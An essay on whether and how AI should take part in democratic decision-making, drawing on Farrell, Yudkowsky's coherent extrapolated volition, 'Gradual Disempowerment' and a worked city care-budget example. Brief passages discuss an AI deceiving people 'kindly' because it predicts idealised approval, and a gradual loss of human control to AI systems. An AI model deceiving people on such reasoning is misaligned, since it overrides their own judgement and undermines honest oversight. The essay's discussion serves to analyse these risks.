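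Advice from a random sample of citizens is weak because officials can ignore it when it is inconvenient. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell draws on the theorist Hanna Pitkin to argue that such a sample can give information about the public, but the public has not authorised the sample's members to act and cannot call them to account. The group has probably dissolved before anyone outside it can object.

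Advice can also become binding without anyone deciding that it should, if officials always follow it. To guard against both dangers, a rule could require elected members to vote on the advice by a fixed date and publish their reasons, whether they accept or reject it.

### Delegates that people can correct

Schneier and Sanders rely on owners to correct their delegates, but few Habermolt users did so. Correcting a delegate also doesn't help an owner form a view, since she needs one before she can notice that the delegate has misrepresented it. Lazar and Manuali think designers could partly solve this by consulting owners repeatedly. But they don't think this would replace meeting an opponent, seeing the question from his side and making concessions, which they value for its own sake.

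Delegates could also make a group's judgement worse. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, when a question has a correct answer, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters make their mistakes independently. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 used delegates that were also right 60% of the time, but ran on one model and made identical mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. With real delegates, the majority's accuracy would fall somewhere in between, because the delegates would know different things about their owners.

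The case for delegates is strongest for decisions their owners would otherwise take no part in. Even there, a city could limit each delegate to named subjects and end its mandate after a year, so that owners who lose interest don't keep delegating indefinitely.

### Judging by results

Instrumentalists have to say which goals are right before they can argue that none of this matters because a well-aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the right goals, would produce better laws.

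Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting experts set an AI's values with letting the people affected set them. Reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether there is a correct answer at all, so we cannot justify imposing values by showing that they are correct. Democratic approaches seek a different justification by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this always works. For example, defenders of democracy who rely on the jury theorem have to assume that there is a correct answer, and the theorem could also support a vote among experts. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation.

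Letting the public decide everything can also produce bad results. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything anybody wants to build. If the Muslims tried to buy land for a mosque, the town would probably vote against the purchase. Masley strongly defends liberal democracy and does not argue for rule by AI. He wants people with different ideas of the good life to share control without imposing those ideas on one another, and he doubts that deliberation will resolve every disagreement about values.

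Masley is also glad that AI models don't follow majority opinion. More Americans think well of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, than think badly of him, and Masley doesn't want chatbots to agree with them. But he is talking about private products that people can refuse to use, and he would reconsider if AI came to run society. A government's AI system is closer to that case, because residents cannot switch to another council's.

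Defenders of the process argument should accept the point about the mosque. If politics shapes what people want, it can lead a majority to want to suppress a minority, and open debate beforehand doesn't make that any better for the minority. But this doesn't mean a machine should decide, because courts and constitutions already limit majorities, and people can argue with judges and amend constitutions.

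### Organised interests

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han argue that researchers studying AI and democracy mostly imagine a democracy without politics, concentrating on random samples of citizens who reason together and then disband. Farrell and Han think people develop their preferences mainly in lasting groups, such as parties, churches and campaigns. Members of these groups bargain with the same people for years, and accept losing now because they may win later.

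One example is an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, whose weights for factors such as age could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to make room for patients and donors' families. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

The other is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and organisations, and 500 child-care centres. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which angered ISAIAH's progressive Christians and pleased many other members. The coalition's leaders met, reworked their shared aims and stayed together. The next year the wider alliance won a large package of social legislation, although it could rely on a majority of only one in the state Senate.

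These cases support the claim that politics shapes preferences, but over years of membership rather than a weekend's discussion. Farrell and Han chose groups that succeeded, and they acknowledge that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power.

A city that consults 100,000 residents one at a time through an AI system may learn a great deal and still leave them with no organisation that can hold officials to a promise. Revel and Pénigaud similarly concede that members of a citizens' assembly come to own their proposals as a group, whereas an AI synthesis of strangers' opinions creates no group that could defend it. Organised interests also miss people. Those who receive care at home, for example, are hard to organise, and a random sample may include some whom a union or a charity would overlook.

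### Predicting the ideal debate

Defenders of government by prediction can still ask the AI to simulate the whole debate. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the most ambitious version of this idea. He wanted a future superintelligence to act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those extrapolated wishes agreed. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

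Yudkowsky's idea answers the process argument better than an opinion poll does, although he was not writing about city councils. It allows preferences to change, and it includes people's influence on one another because he did not want to know what each person would conclude in isolation.

The outcome of a discussion can depend on how it starts. In the town that had to choose between flats, a school and a park, the topic of discussion decided the winner. Suppose a city simulates 1,000 fair debates about closing a day centre for elderly people, and residents end up in favour in 550 and against in 450. If the city enacts the more common result, it uses a simulation to settle a question that its residents could still decide either way.

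Yudkowsky foresaw this unpredictability, which he calls "spread", and wants the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made. He also thinks the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific outcome. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, says the AI should ignore matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, such as pizza toppings. These wishes probably don't agree on many budget disputes either, so the proposal would leave those disputes to the people involved.

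Others doubt that people's wishes would have much in common. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that ideas of human flourishing lead to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people's moralities are particular to their cultures, and that there is no hidden common goal for an AI to discover.

An extrapolated decision is also hard to contest. If a citizen objects, the government can reply that she would agree if she had thought about it longer, and treat her objection as evidence that she hasn't. Revel and Pénigaud warn that anyone who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. Yudkowsky accepts this about human beings, and says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's real wishes while that person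 protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and considers using a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. This check would give the public less control than it has over a mayor, whom voters can remove.

Somebody must also choose the ideal conditions, including what the simulated citizens know, whom they meet and how the system combines their conclusions. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes. He hoped the system could ask people, suitably extrapolated, how they would want to be extrapolated, and then rewrite itself, but it would need a starting procedure before it could ask.

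The choice of procedure can have disastrous results. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky discusses a rule proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which a randomly chosen bargainer becomes dictator if the bargainers fail to agree. Suppose 99% of people would use that power to create a world worth +1 to the others, and 1% would create one worth −100. The lottery's expected value is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 99% would do better to give the 1% everything they demanded. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the flaw and says he might have missed it himself.

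*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also warns that an AI of this kind would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of kindly deception. It proposes minimum standards, such as accuracy and honesty, that no prediction of people's wishes could override.

Short predictions are still useful as advice. A system could tell a resident that people often change their minds when they learn what the day centre costs per visitor, give her the figure, and ask what she thinks. She could then reject the prediction, as Fred could if a friend told him about box B.

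### Control before the vote

People could keep every formal right to vote and still lose control of what their government does. Suppose a council's AI reduces fifty ways of closing a budget gap to three, all of which cut home visits. Even if residents vote freely and officials count the votes honestly, home visits will fall whichever option wins. A system that chooses which facts or neighbours' comments residents see first can have a similar effect that is harder to notice.

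Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could spread through a whole society without any AI system seizing power. They distinguish explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control people have because institutions cannot work without them. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without force, so it has a reason to keep them fairly content. The danger develops as follows:

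1. AI does more and more work better or more cheaply than people, and organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
2. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
3. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship through which people come to want things.
4. Firms that profit from this use their wealth to influence politics and opinion, which weakens attempts to limit them.

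Elections might continue, but voters would increasingly want what the systems around them had led them to want, and the government could manage without voters' cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues infer this from incentives and do not measure how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. AI has kept improving quickly since 2025, so that assumption has held so far. The second step is more doubtful. Law, habit or conviction might lead a government to keep serving its citizens even if it needed them less. Even Masley, who dislikes most complaints that AI is undemocratic, fears that it could take away ordinary people's economic leverage.

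If the public needs influence before the vote, it also needs some influence over the AI systems themselves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies points at which the people affected could have a say, including whether to build a system at all, which data to collect, how to label them, what to train the model to optimise and how it behaves in use. The paper treats the finished AI as a kind of voting rule that turns people's preferences into decisions. An auditor could then test it as theorists test voting rules, for instance by checking whether an option can lose by gaining supporters.

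Bachmann and colleagues add that some groups may deserve more weight than others, and that the public should settle the weights too. Suppose people who receive care want 80% of new money to go to home visits, family carers want 50% and other taxpayers want 20%. With equal weights, home visits get 50%. Doubling the taxpayers' weight lowers this to (80 + 50 + 2 × 20) / 4 = 42.5%, and to an outsider the change would look like a technical setting. Bachmann and colleagues accept that people still need to discuss the choices first, because the framework takes preferences as inputs. They have not tested it on a real system.

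In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want the public to decide a much larger question, which is how fast the most powerful AI should advance. They propose a global citizens' assembly on this question, independent of companies and governments. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Farrell's objection applies here too, because no electorate would have authorised the assembly or be able to remove its members.

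### A care budget from start to finish

A hypothetical city spends £100 million a year on adult care and has to save £6 million. The table shows what an AI system could do at each stage of the decision if people's wants form partly as it is made.

| Stage | AI could | AI should not |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Sort residents' proposals and point out gaps | Choose the shortlist |
| Information | Answer questions, translate and forecast costs | Be the only source, or promote the council's favourite option |
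| Discussion | Take notes, invite quiet people to speak, draft text for the group to amend | Stand in for people who are absent |
| Vote | Explain the ballot and estimate who is missing | Cast, weight or fill in votes |
| Execution | Plan visits, draft assessments, flag inconsistent decisions | Cut anyone's care unless an official can overrule it |
| Revision | Compare the results with what voters heard beforehand | Renew the budget on a prediction that people still agree |

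Organisers usually have too much control over the agenda even without AI. Revel and Pénigaud observe that citizens' assemblies tend to inherit questions that somebody else framed. The city could invite proposals in people's own words and let a panel of residents, carers' groups and care workers choose the shortlist. This might take a month, and few people will write in. To check whether the AI's sorting left anything out, staff could read 100 submissions chosen at random. If 5% of all submissions mention a problem, the chance that the sample includes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%. If only 1% mention it, the chance is 63%, so people whose point was left out also need a way to complain.

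Residents looking for information could choose between two systems from different suppliers. Groups on each side could check the briefing for errors, which might add two or three weeks. The warning sign would be if residents whom the city had assigned at random to one system ended up with different opinions from those who used the other.

Discussion takes up the most of participants' time. Sixty residents who attend three two-hour sessions spend 360 hours in total, but in Enríquez and colleagues' view AI should not shorten the part in which they weigh one another's reasons. Lazar and Manuali suspect that some AI-written statements win support by being vague, so a group may appear to agree when it does not. Organisers could check by asking everyone who endorsed "protect the most vulnerable" whether it means keeping the day centre open, since the group has not agreed if half say yes and half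 say no.

Anybody should be able to recount the vote. Because turnout may be low, as it was in Aarau, the city could reasonably leave the final vote to elected councillors, who would have to explain any departure from what residents recommended. If residents vote themselves, the AI could estimate how those who didn't vote would have voted. If it predicts that they would have reversed the result, the city has a good reason to extend voting and knock on more doors, but it should not change the count.

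Once the budget passes, staff turn it into hours of care for particular people, and the policy can change again as they do so. If an official approves 999 of 1,000 AI recommendations, the system may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading them. Auditors could test this by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many she rejects. Human checks make decisions slower and more expensive, but they also keep enough trained staff in place for the city to abandon the system if it ever wants to.

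For the final stage, the city could let the savings lapse after two years unless it votes to renew them, and hold an earlier vote if enough people petition for one. Repeated votes tire people, and turnout may fall each time. If nobody ever challenges the budget, the city could use Elster's check for resignation and offer residents a real chance to change it. It is also a bad sign if reversing the savings becomes more expensive every year because the city has sold the day centre or its staff have left.

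### Emergencies, expertise, minorities and time

Some decisions cannot wait for public deliberation. In a heatwave, a city may want an AI system to redirect care visits within minutes. Residents can decide beforehand what the system may do and when that power expires, and review afterwards what it did. Someone other than the official who uses the power should decide whether the emergency continues, because that official may find it convenient to keep the power.

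Technical questions look easier to hand over. A forecast of demand for care can soon be checked against actual demand, and nobody needs to vote on the model's equations. But a technical setting can contain a choice about values. In the kidney algorithm, the weight given to age was also a judgement about whose life to prolong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the work so that the public says which considerations matter and experts add any that people have missed.

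Majorities should not be able to vote away a minority's basic protections, however well they have deliberated. In the care budget, the law might guarantee every disabled resident help with washing and eating, and leave only spending beyond that to the vote. Before the vote, an AI system could work out how each option would affect small groups, because those effects may not show up in averages.

The people with most at stake often have the least time to take part. Enríquez and colleagues point out that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and skill at speaking, and leave out many working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. A woman who looks after her father all day can't attend three sessions unless someone else does it for her. The city could pay for that care, accept a recorded message, or let her name a carers' group to speak for her. She might also choose an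 AI delegate, which is better than having no say.

A resident who spent two hours on each of 200 council decisions a year would need 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, so most decisions will go ahead without most people taking part. To keep some control, a resident needs to hear about a decision that harms her, and she and others need to be able to force the council to reopen it while it can still be undone.
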